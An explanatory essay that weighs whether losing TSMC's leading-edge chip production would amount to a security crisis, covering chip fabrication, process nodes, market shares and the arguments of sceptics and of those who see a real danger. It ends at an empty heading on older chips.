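# Whether Losing Access to the Newest Chips Would Be a Security Crisis: The Lag-and-Rollback Argument

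## How chips are made and who makes the newest ones

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It makes the bulk of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has not ruled out taking by force. Many governments therefore see the chip supply as a national security risk.

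The lag-and-rollback argument is a reply to that concern. Other chipmakers trail TSMC by only a few generations of manufacturing technology, so if the world lost TSMC, production of new chips would roll back to the somewhat older processes those companies already run. That would set computing back a few years, a setback the world could bear and not a security crisis.

A short lag in technology may not mean a short interruption in supply, because the remaining makers would need enough factory space for the work and chip designs that fit their factories.

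### From design to finished chip

The H100, an AI processor that the American company Nvidia released in 2022, is a logic chip, meaning that it processes data, whereas memory chips store it. Nvidia is a fabless company, one that designs chips but owns no chip factory, or "fab". TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. This division of labour dates from 1987, when Morris Chang set up TSMC as part of a Taiwanese government plan for a chip industry. According to *Chips and China*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, Chang had noticed that engineers who wanted to start their own chip companies could not raise the money for a factory. Nvidia began in 1993 with $20 million.

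According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, engineers turn a list of requirements into an abstract model of the circuit's logic. They design some components themselves and license others from vendors. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then translates the model into a physical layout that specifies where every transistor and wire goes. Throughout the process, the engineers simulate the design and check it for errors. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Once the layout passes its final checks, the designers send the files to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

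Mask makers convert the layout into photomasks, plates that work like stencils and each carry the pattern of one layer. Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a mask. Developing the chemical opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. Machines repeat this layer by layer to form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the metal wires that join them. Between these steps, they implant impurities that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface and check for defects. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

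The finished wafer usually goes to a different plant for packaging. The plant cuts it into individual chips, or dies, tests them, encloses the good ones in a protective cover and tests them again at extreme temperatures and voltages. The H100 also needs advanced packaging, which joins dies closely in one package. TSMC mounts the processor die beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive, so that data can move quickly between them. TSMC's version of advanced packaging is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and a shortage of it can limit chip supply by itself. The research group Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. A factory that can make only the processor die is therefore not enough to replace TSMC for AI chips.

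Different countries lead at different steps. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, mapped which countries led each step as of 2022. It counted design, equipment and materials by the company's home country, and fabrication and packaging by the plant's location.

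| Step | Who led in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Design software and licensed components | United States, with Britain strong in licensed components |
| Chip design | United States (51% of the market) |
| Manufacturing equipment | United States, Japan and the European Union (about 90% together) |
| Materials | Mainland China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan |
| Fabrication of logic chips below 10 nm | Taiwan and South Korea (all of it) |
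| Assembly, testing and packaging | Mainland China and Taiwan (nearly 60% together) |

TSMC depends on suppliers abroad. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

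### What a process node is

A process node, or process generation, is a generation of chip-making technology, sold under a name such as "5 nm". The number once tracked the size of features on the chip, so a smaller number meant smaller transistors, but no part of a "3 nm" chip measures 3 nanometres. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, the industry used to distinguish "full nodes", such as the step from 45 to 32 nm, from smaller "half-node" improvements such as 28 nm. Below about 14 or 16 nm the distinction lost its meaning, because progress came more from new transistor shapes, and names became partly marketing.

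Process names are not comparable between companies either. Intel, the American chipmaker, struggled for years to ship its 10 nm process, which was closer to TSMC's 7 nm than to TSMC's 10 nm. Intel later renamed an improved version "Intel 7". According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, the industry's 2022 figures apparently still counted Intel 7 as 10 nm, which left Intel with no share of production below 10 nm.

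Some moves to a smaller node do require a new transistor design or new equipment. Below 22 nm, chipmakers had to replace flat transistors with upright ones, called FinFETs, and both design and production became more expensive. According to the OECD, factories need EUV machines to make chips at 5 nm and below.

The leading edge means the one or two newest nodes in mass production, which in December 2026 are 2 nm and 3 nm. Together they brought in 41 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Korean news report by Park Ji-eun (2026), with another 28 percent from 5 nm and 10 percent from 7 nm. Most of TSMC's wafer revenue thus comes from older nodes. Mature nodes, usually 28 nm and above, still account for most chips by number. Manufacturers use them to make microcontrollers, radio chips and power controls, and many customers want the same chip for as long as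 they sell the product that contains it. Stratechery reported in 2022 that TSMC was still running a factory from 1990.

### Why a design belongs to one foundry

Engineers design and check a chip for one particular process, using a process design kit from the foundry. The kit includes design rules, which set limits such as the narrowest wire the factory can print reliably and the smallest gap between two wires. It also contains models of how the transistors behave electrically.

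Engineers assemble most of a logic chip from a cell library, a collection of small ready-drawn circuits, instead of drawing each transistor. Each cell does something simple, such as comparing two bits or storing one. It is designed to the rules of one manufacturing process, and its supplier has worked out its speed and power consumption only for that process. Many of the larger components that designers license, such as the circuits that connect a processor to its memory, are also specific to one process.

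Changing foundries changes all of this. Engineers can reuse the chip's logical description, because it records only what the circuit computes, but they have to lay the chip out again with different cells, check that signals still arrive on time, and order new masks. This work is called porting, and it is necessary even when two foundries' processes have the same name, because a layout for TSMC's 3 nm process would break the design rules of Samsung's.

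Chip companies settle most designs one to three years before production, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. Tung gives this as one reason why demand for 3 nm chips has gone almost entirely to TSMC.

### Density, yield and capacity

Because node names are unreliable, engineers usually compare processes by transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Density doesn't measure yield, the share of chips on a wafer that are free of fatal defects, or wafer capacity, the number of wafers a factory can process in a month at a given node. A factory's monthly output of working chips is its wafer capacity multiplied by the number of chips that fit on a wafer and by the yield.

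A made-up example shows how strongly density and defects interact. Suppose a design needs 80 billion transistors. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip covers 400 square millimetres, and about 176 fit on a 300 mm wafer, ignoring waste at the round edge. On an older process with half that density, the chip covers 800 square millimetres and only 88 fit. Larger chips are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area, the share of chips of area *A* with no defects is *e*^(−*AD*). With one defect per ten square centimetres, 67 percent of the smaller chips work and 45 percent of the larger ones. The denser process therefore gives about 118 good chips per wafer and the older one about 40, so a factory on the older process would need about three times as many wafers to make the same number of chips. Designers can reduce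 this gap by splitting a chip into smaller dies and joining them in one package, though this uses more packaging capacity.

Capacity differs greatly between companies. *Foundry 2.0*, a March 2026 analysis for the research firm IDC (Zeng, 2026), puts TSMC's target for 3 nm alone at 165,000 wafers a month. According to the OECD, the average factory for advanced logic handles 72,000 8-inch wafers a month, equivalent to about 32,000 of today's 12-inch wafers. TSMC's target for one node therefore equals the capacity of about five average factories.

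A maker can be close to TSMC in technology and still be small in volume. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first were not expected until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Yet TSMC's second-quarter revenue was nearly $40.2 billion, about twelve times the $3.26 billion of Samsung's foundry business, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Yield is also hard to judge from a launch date. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer now that TSMC's 2 nm lines are short of capacity, and Lee (2026) treats Samsung's yield as the deciding factor in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

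### How much of the world's production is in Taiwan

TSMC's share of worldwide foundry revenue rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). TrendForce put the share at 72.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint, which counts somewhat differently, put it at 75 percent for the third quarter, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). The share is much lower under a broader definition that includes companies making non-memory chips for themselves. Zeng expects it to be 44 percent for 2026 on that basis.

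Taiwan's share of the foundry market differs from TSMC's because Taiwan has other foundries and TSMC has some factories abroad. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute projected the island's share at 78.6 percent of foundry output by value in 2025, Tung reports, and more than 90 percent of TSMC's total capacity was in Taiwan late that year. In 2023 Taiwan had 75.2 percent of foundry revenue, according to the institute, but only about 46 percent of the world's foundry capacity in wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest. The revenue share is higher because wafers at the newest nodes sell for far more than wafers at old ones, and Taiwan makes most of the newest. Its share of capacity at 16 nm and below was 68 percent in 2023.

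The figure that politicians and journalists quote most often is higher than any of these. For example, *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that TSMC makes "around 90 percent of the world's leading-edge semiconductors". The number comes from Boston Consulting Group, which found that Taiwan produced 92 percent of logic chips below 10 nm in 2019. Statista puts such chips at about 2 percent of the world's chip-making capacity at the time, and the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) puts them at less than 5 percent. The 92 percent figure excludes memory, older logic and the chips that manage power or handle radio signals. It is also old. For 2022, Varadarajan and colleagues put Taiwan's share below 10 nm at 69 percent and South Korea's at 31 percent. "90 percent" is still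 a fair description of AI processors, nearly all of which TSMC makes, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI.

Taiwan's production of older chips matters just as much to the lag-and-rollback argument, because a rollback would depend on it. In 2022 the island had 40 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips between 10 and 22 nm. Tom's Hardware puts its share at 28 nm and older at 30 percent, just behind mainland China's 33 percent. A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's newest lines would probably stop Taiwan's older lines too.

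## The case that the danger is overstated

People who consider the danger overstated argue that if Taiwan's factories stopped, Samsung and Intel would still make processors. Factories in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea would still make the older chips that run cars, power stations and missiles. Chips already in phones, data centres and weapons would keep working. New chips would resemble those of a few years earlier, which banks, hospitals and armies relied on at the time without anyone calling it a security crisis.

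The fullest statement of this view is a January 2026 comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The commenter, alephnerd, cites no sources and says TSMC is not really a bottleneck for national security. Most weapons use microcontrollers and processors that factories can make at 28 to 90 nm, or at 14 to 22 nm. More advanced systems need only a graphics processor comparable to Nvidia's Pascal or Volta, or a phone processor comparable to Apple's A11. Nvidia and Apple released those chips in 2016 and 2017, and TSMC made them on 16, 12 and 10 nm processes. In this account, power electronics and chips that use compounds such as gallium nitride instead of silicon are what have held weapons makers back. China is the vulnerable side there, because most Chinese manufacturers still depend on gallium nitride wafers from TSMC, which plans to stop making them by 2027.

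alephnerd writes that, at worst, a war between the United States and China would bring "a mass reversion back to 2018-22 level technology", which the world could live with. From December 2026, that would be a step back of four to eight years. AI hardware changed a lot between 2018 and 2022, when Nvidia's best data-centre processor went from a Volta chip to the H100.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the claims of alephnerd and like-minded sceptics form an argument with five premises:

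1. Samsung and Intel trail TSMC by only one or two process generations.
2. Designers can move their chips to other makers at a bounded cost in money and time.
3. Older chips are good enough for most uses.
4. Weapons mostly contain older chips.
5. Factories outside Taiwan can make enough chips to meet the most important needs.

If all five claims hold, losing TSMC would be a temporary setback and would not decide a war or a rivalry between states. Sceptics seldom state the claim about factories. alephnerd made it only after another commenter objected.

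### A short lag and a delay of years

In a 2023 exchange about AI forecasts, the two sides largely agreed on how far TSMC's rivals lagged but at first disagreed about what the lag meant. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They counted a Chinese invasion of Taiwan among the events that could derail progress, because TSMC made all advanced AI chips. A reader objected online that this gave TSMC too much weight, estimating that Samsung was only about one generation behind and Intel about two. Samsung had reached 3 nm first, though reportedly with poor yields and under a label that meant little. The reader added that Nvidia had been using Samsung until about a year earlier. That was true of Nvidia's 2020 gaming processors, but TSMC made the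 data-centre chip of the same generation.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had never thought such AI would be impossible without TSMC. They expected a delay of a handful of years and listed the causes. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to find out how far it could get out of its existing contracts. Engineers from both companies would have to port Nvidia's designs, get new masks made and fix early production defects. Finally, chipmakers would have to build new factories to serve TSMC's other customers, such as Apple, and to restore Nvidia's old volumes. Investors might hold back meanwhile, not knowing whether the conflict would spread or fade.

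They also described two situations in which Samsung's short lag would help Nvidia little. In 2023, Apple would probably have outbid Nvidia, because it was earning about $10 billion a month in profit that it would lose without chips. In an imagined 2035, Nvidia has grown so large that it already fills Samsung's lines as well as TSMC's, so it has nowhere to move its orders. Amazon's and Google's reported interest in Samsung is a step in that direction, because their orders would use up the capacity a rollback would need.

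The reader accepted that a delay of a couple of years could matter if the forecast event was likely to come just before 2043. Both sides therefore ended up agreeing on a setback of a few years, as the lag-and-rollback argument predicts, and its importance depended on the deadline. In a war, the deadlines are much nearer than 2043.

The lag now looks smaller than the estimated one or two generations, at least judging by node names, which supports the sceptics. Samsung and Intel have both brought 2 nm devices to market before TSMC.

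### Moving the designs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has supported the claim that companies can move their designs. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2024, he said that Nvidia used TSMC because it was the best in its field by a large margin, but that "we can always bring up others" (Taipei Times, 2024). He said Nvidia keeps enough intellectual property in-house to shift from one factory to another. The new process might be worse and the chips slower or more expensive, he said, "but we will be able to provide a supply" (Wccftech, *NVIDIA CEO Says He Can Switch From TSMC If Needed*). Huang was reassuring investors, and in those remarks he did not say how many chips Nvidia could supply or by when.

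Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), agrees with the sceptics that the lag would be small, but doubts that chip designs could move quickly. He places Intel "in the ballpark" of TSMC, but says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process, which is why designers stay with TSMC even when its capacity runs short. Building new factories also takes two to three years, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, so the $52–56 billion that the company planned to invest in 2026 would add little output before 2028. Thompson also doubts that companies will pay to develop a second supplier as insurance against a war that may never come. He expects them to do so only once they see how much revenue the shortage at TSMC is costing them. If he is right, moving designs in an emergency will be costly because few companies will have prepared for it.

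### Good enough for what?

Two other commenters challenged alephnerd on whether older chips would be good enough. One, Legend2440, argued that today's weapons are left over from earlier wars, that drones can overwhelm defences built to stop missiles, and that a new war would probably depend on autonomous drones with high-end AI chips. Counting the chips in today's arsenals doesn't answer this objection, which is about weapons that armies have yet to buy.

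The other commenter, joe_mamba, would have accepted 2018 technology at 2018 prices, but expected such chips to cost ten times as much, without saying why. joe_mamba also expected the shortage to affect the cars and trucks that bring food to supermarkets. alephnerd replied that most capacity for making older chips is already outside Taiwan and China, and that Samsung and Intel have caught up in 5 and 7 nm capacity. alephnerd added that Taiwanese companies have spread much of their packaging and testing to Southeast Asia, India and the United States.

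The claim about older chips does not fit the Tom's Hardware figures, which put only 37 percent of the world's capacity at 28 nm and older outside Taiwan and mainland China. If a war stopped only Taiwan's factories, 70 percent would remain. Some of that capacity would already be serving other customers, so joe_mamba's worry about prices is still reasonable even if the tenfold figure is a guess.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with this one

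Chi-hung Wei was similarly reassuring but did not claim that the world could fall back on other makers. In The Diplomat's *Are Semiconductors a National Security Issue?* (April 2022), Wei argued that American dependence on East Asia is safe because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are on America's side and a Chinese invasion is unlikely. TSMC, for example, had stopped shipments to the Chinese company Huawei, halted deliveries to Russia and offered the US Commerce Department data on its supply chains. Wei therefore wanted governments to let the market decide where factories are built. A plant in the United States costs about 30 percent more over ten years than one in Taiwan or South Korea.

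Part of this reasoning depends on the loss of TSMC being serious. Wei warned that moving TSMC's work abroad would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. If other makers could replace TSMC cheaply, the shield would already be weak. Wei also understated China's progress, writing that companies such as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, could produce only 45 nm chips. Within months, analysts were examining a 7 nm chip from SMIC.

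Another group of writers argues that chips do not justify a war. McCallion (2022) makes this case in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, written for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy. He responds to fears that China would capture TSMC's factories and that a blockade or long war would cut off their output. In his view, China could not run captured factories for long because the United States and its allies control essential supplies such as ASML's lithography machines.

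McCallion concedes that chip buyers could not quickly find substitutes if supply were cut off. He quotes an industry study's estimates that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost makers of electronic devices $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries permanently would take the rest of the world at least three years and $350 billion.

A war would cost much more. McCallion cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war with China would cut American output by 5 to 10 percent. In an economy of about $25 trillion, that is $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion, not counting deaths or the risk of nuclear weapons. Fighting would probably not save the factories either. Supporters of a firmer American commitment can reply that deterrence would prevent both the war and the loss of the chips. McCallion doubts this, because China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does and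 might attack early if it saw American forces building up. Knowing how far Samsung trails TSMC would not settle this dispute.

Some of McCallion's points count against the lag-and-rollback argument. He lists the F-35 fighter among the products that need advanced logic chips, which in 2022 only TSMC and Samsung could reliably make at scale. He also puts SMIC about four years behind the leaders and calls that "a lifetime" in this industry.

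Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, applies the case against war to TSMC's investment of a quarter of a trillion dollars in ten US plants. He welcomes the plants, which should make the United States less dependent on foreign suppliers in a crisis. But he fears that the money may come to look like "a large bribe" that draws Washington into defending Taiwan. He argues that protecting TSMC's factories there cannot be a rationale for American military intervention.

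In the Quincy Institute's *Taiwan* (September 2025), Michael Swaine says Taiwan makes about 60 percent of the world's most sophisticated chips and argues that Western countries could replicate that capacity for far less than the cost of a war. Joseph Solis-Mullen goes further in the Libertarian Institute's *Even Realists Overstate the ‘China Threat’* (2025), writing that the United States does not need Taiwan for trade, military positioning or economic security. His essay never mentions chips, so it is not evidence about the effect of losing them.

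Other writers doubt that chips have much to do with the conflict over Taiwan. The Taipei Times' *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025) points out that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of the Chinese Communist Party's control since 1945, while the island has been a chip power for at most two decades. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary also argues that proposals to destroy TSMC's factories overstate the importance of chips in China-Taiwan relations. alephnerd calls the two issues "orthogonal". These writers may be right about what would cause a war, but the world would lose the same factories whatever the cause.

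### Recovering faster than China

Among the scholars who favour restraint, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities comes closest to the lag-and-rollback argument. In *The Taiwan Fixation*, Kavanagh and Wertheim (2025) opposed sending American forces to fight for Taiwan but granted that a Chinese invasion would trigger an "economic meltdown". In Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* (March 2026), Kavanagh described the loss of Taiwan's advanced chips as a serious blow that the United States could manage.

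Kavanagh's reason is that the United States depends less on TSMC than China does. Both countries rely on the company, but American companies own the software and intellectual property behind the most sophisticated chips, while Chinese chipmakers still lag. The United States would need time to expand manufacturing and packaging, but unlike China, it would have access to the necessary technology. Kavanagh cites an industry projection that the United States will be able to make about 30 percent of the most advanced chips by 2032. She also wants the government to stockpile older chips as a "good enough" fallback, which amounts to preparing a rollback in advance.

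The projection is for 2032, six years away, and leaves about 70 percent of the most advanced production in other countries. Kavanagh accepts that the disruption would be worse if war came before the new factories were ready, so she wants Washington to use diplomacy and economic incentives to delay a conflict.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The writers rely on different claims, even where their conclusions sound alike.

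| Who | Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| alephnerd | At worst, a return to 2018–22 technology | All five premises |
| The online critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Advanced AI is feasible without TSMC | A short lag, movable designs and enough factories |
| Huang, in the Taipei Times | Nvidia could still supply chips | Movable designs and free factory space |
| Wei, in The Diplomat | Governments should leave factories to the market | Friendly suppliers and no war |
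| McCallion and Goldstein | Chips do not justify a war | A war costs more than the lost chips |
| Swaine, for the Quincy Institute | Taiwan does not justify a war | Others can rebuild its capacity for less than a war costs |
| Kavanagh, for Brookings | The United States could manage the loss | It would recover faster than China, and older chips would serve for a while |

The lag-and-rollback argument could hold even if some of its premises are false. If the lag were ten years, armies whose weapons use 28 to 90 nm chips could still replace those chips, so the claim about military power might stand. If older chips proved inadequate for important work, a lag of one generation would still keep the loss small. The difficulty of moving designs between factories would largely determine how long the interruption lasted for Nvidia, but it matters little to Intel, which makes many of its processors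 in its own factories.

A company with TSMC's technology but a tenth of its capacity can make only about a tenth as many chips. Rolling back to an older process also increases the need for capacity, because each wafer gives fewer good chips of the same design. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on plenty of spare capacity at slightly older nodes, and much of the world's capacity at those nodes is also in Taiwan.

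The claim that losing the newest chips would not decide a contest between rival states is also hard to reconcile with the reassurance that Wei, McCallion and Kavanagh all find in China's lag. Wei put that lag at two generations or more, and McCallion at about four years. If a gap of that size protects the United States, falling back by the same amount should hurt it. And if older chips are good enough to fight a war, as alephnerd believes, China's lag does little to hold China back.

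By Kavanagh's reasoning, the danger is overstated because both countries would lose TSMC and the United States would recover first. That depends on China still needing TSMC when a war starts. But McCallion argues that if losing Taiwan's chips could deter Beijing at all, Beijing would probably wait until it was self-sufficient before seriously considering an attack.

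## The case that the danger is real

People who consider the danger real give three reasons. The quantity argument is that the world would have far fewer chips as well as slower ones, and could not rebuild the lost production for years. The AI argument is that American AI runs on chips that Taiwanese companies make and assemble, so the United States could lose its lead over China if it were cut off. The older-chips argument is that the weak point is instead the cheap, older chips that run cars and weapons and that China increasingly makes.

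### Fewer chips as well as slower ones

Some of the gloomiest estimates come from *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, an August 2022 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. The host, Jordan Schneider, interviewed Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade group, and Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy. Breckenfeld expected the supply of new smartphones and servers to dry up. Google and Amazon would still have their existing servers but couldn't add more, so cloud computing would stop growing.

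Breckenfeld expected recovery to be slow. The United States, Japan and South Korea would have to build new factories, and he thought "a few years" was optimistic for that. The factories would then have to reach good yields on processes that most companies find hard. TSMC knows how to do this but guards its methods closely, and in the worst case a war would also put its engineers out of reach. Even if a company could finish a factory in three years, he said, it would not be running at capacity by then. He estimated "a decade behind, at least".

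Khan argued that nobody has spare capacity for advanced chips. The pandemic shortages mostly affected particular cheap parts, such as the chips that drive displays, whereas losing Taiwan would remove nearly all the advanced ones at once. He also recalled TSMC's leadership saying that the company could build factories abroad but kept the centre of its knowledge in Taiwan. An engineer who flies to Arizona to fix a problem loses two days and arrives jet-lagged. Breckenfeld added that suppliers also keep staff close by, and that ASML has teams next to TSMC's factories. He therefore thought China could destroy Taiwan's chip industry but could not take it over. Taiwan's value is in its workforce, he said, whereas Ukraine's farmland and gas would be worth something even with nobody living there.

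Chris Miller, an economic historian who wrote *Chip War*, described another obstacle in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*. The complex machines that make chips are in limited supply, and they contain chips themselves, so toolmakers fell behind during the pandemic shortage. Miller also explained why losing a third of the chip supply can stop much more than a third of production. Carmakers could not finish a car that was missing even one chip, and they had to park thousands of cars while they waited for the last part.

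The quantity argument contradicts the sceptics' claim that factories outside Taiwan can make enough chips, and it holds however short the lag is. Rolling back to older processes would not solve the problem either, because Taiwan also makes many of the older chips.

### What supports the figure of 15 years

The most dramatic claim in the episode comes from the introduction, which Schneider wrote with Pradyumna Prasad, rather than from either guest. They said that replacing Taiwan's chip industry would take trillions of dollars, and that even once that spending began, global production would "fall to early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". They gave no source or calculation. Their other numbers are loose too. In the same sentence they said the engineering know-how would take decades to recover, and later in the conversation Schneider talked of sending the United States back to 1990.

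"Early 2000s levels" might refer to the number of chips. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), which Breckenfeld's own association, SIA, commissioned with Boston Consulting Group, puts Taiwan's share of the world's wafer capacity at 20 percent in 2019. Losing that share would return the world to the early 2000s only if output had grown by just a quarter since then, and it had grown by far more. If the phrase refers to technology, it is also wrong. The newest chips of the early 2000s were made with 130 and 90 nm processes, while Samsung and Intel now make chips at 2 nm.

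The figure could be right only if losing Taiwan also stopped factories in other countries. Schneider and Prasad hinted at this when they wrote that Taiwanese companies monopolise several small parts of the supply chain, particularly difficult materials. Such bottlenecks exist. BCG and SIA describe one in C4F6, a gas chipmakers use to etch flash memory. Worldwide sales were only about $250 million in 2019, but a factory that has calibrated its process for the gas cannot switch to another. Losing one of the three main producing countries could cost memory makers $10 billion to $18 billion in revenue. Those countries are Japan, Russia and South Korea, so the example shows how a bottleneck works but is not evidence of one in Taiwan. BCG and SIA also expected new suppliers to be ready in two to three years.

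BCG and SIA also produced the estimate, quoted by McCallion, that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. This is much lower than ChinaTalk's "trillions" and 15 years, but it is a minimum and covers building capacity, not matching TSMC's yields. The cost has probably risen, since TSMC alone has now committed $265 billion to the United States. Breckenfeld's estimate of a "decade" allows for the lost skills, but it is an expert's guess made in conversation, and he exempted Samsung, which he said also gets good yields from difficult processes. Khan thought some engineers would escape from Taiwan and take their knowledge to other factories, which would shorten the delay.

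The Semiconductor Industry Association was not neutral. Its summary of the 2021 study, *Study Identifies Benefits and Vulnerabilities of Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, used the three-year estimate to argue for government action, and President Biden signed $50 billion of chip subsidies into law in the month of the podcast. Estimates between three and ten years have some reasoning behind them, but nothing supports 15. The quantity argument does not need 15 years, because a three-year shortage would be long enough to do most of the damage that Breckenfeld and Miller describe.

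### American AI and Taiwanese factories

The leading AI companies use different chip designers but largely the same manufacturers, as Sherry Hsiao explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system for data centres relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. AMD's competing system, Helios, relies on Taiwanese companies such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, which packages chips, and Wiwynn, which builds servers. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the American company Broadcom and had TSMC make it. Moving processor manufacturing to Samsung or Intel would therefore replace only one of the things that American AI companies get from Taiwan.

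The usual answer to this danger is to build chip factories in Arizona. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in Arizona will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because the plants are short of workers and water. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) thought the United States was unlikely to gain any real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030 (*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*).

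A chip made in Arizona may still have to go through Taiwan. In October 2025, Jensen Huang visited TSMC's Phoenix factory to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States. The chip was unfinished and had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging, according to Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Mickle also reports an unofficial Taiwanese rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, so Arizona's chips were a generation behind. Taiwanese staff help run the Arizona plants, so if Breckenfeld is right about the engineers, the plants would struggle in a war even after packaging moved there.

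Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, makes the broadest version of the AI argument. In his November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan*, summarised by Voice of America (2026), he borrows Huang's picture of AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He writes that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to get one. Lin (2026) had put it more strongly in June, in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*: "If any single layer is missing, the entire system collapses."

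Lin has an obvious interest in persuading Americans of this. Trump has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, and part of the November essay rebuts that claim. Asked about the essay, the State Department praised Taiwan as a trading partner and welcomed TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona, but did not repeat the word "indispensable". Some Americans go as far as Lin. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former technology official at the White House National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future.

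Lin's claim of a collapse is too strong. If the supply of new chips stopped, AI companies could still train and run models on the chips already in American data centres, but they would lose growth. How much that matters depends on how far the American lead comes from having more and better chips, and the evidence is mixed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that a shortage of computing power forced the Chinese company DeepSeek to delay a model, and that its chief executive called access to advanced chips the company's most significant challenge. Yet they also say that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and Hsiao, a year later, thought that the gap had narrowed. A sceptic could argue that Chinese companies have come this close with worse chips. But they may have done so partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hsiao mentions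 accusations that Chinese companies do this.

The AI argument contradicts the claim that older chips are good enough, even if alephnerd's estimate of a return to 2018–22 technology is correct. If the United States leads China by months, a setback of several years would be much larger than that lead, and whether the United States stayed ahead would depend on how far China also fell back.

Kavanagh's reassurance depends on China continuing to need TSMC, and Hsiao's article gives a reason to doubt that. Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. American export controls had already cut off many of those orders, and China would have less to lose if it bought even less from TSMC.

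Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to win the AI race, they might want to stop the flow of chips from Taiwan, and they would have to act before Arizona could supply American companies without Taiwan's help. The silicon shield would then work in reverse, since the factories would be a reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict such an attack. They think politics will remain Beijing's main consideration, and they point to China's weak economy, doubts about its army, and the possibility that its leaders do not believe the predictions about AI. Hsiao argues that a government that wanted TSMC's factories for itself would not be teaching its own companies to do without them. That counts against a war to capture the factories, but not against one to deny them to the United States.

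### Older chips as the weak point

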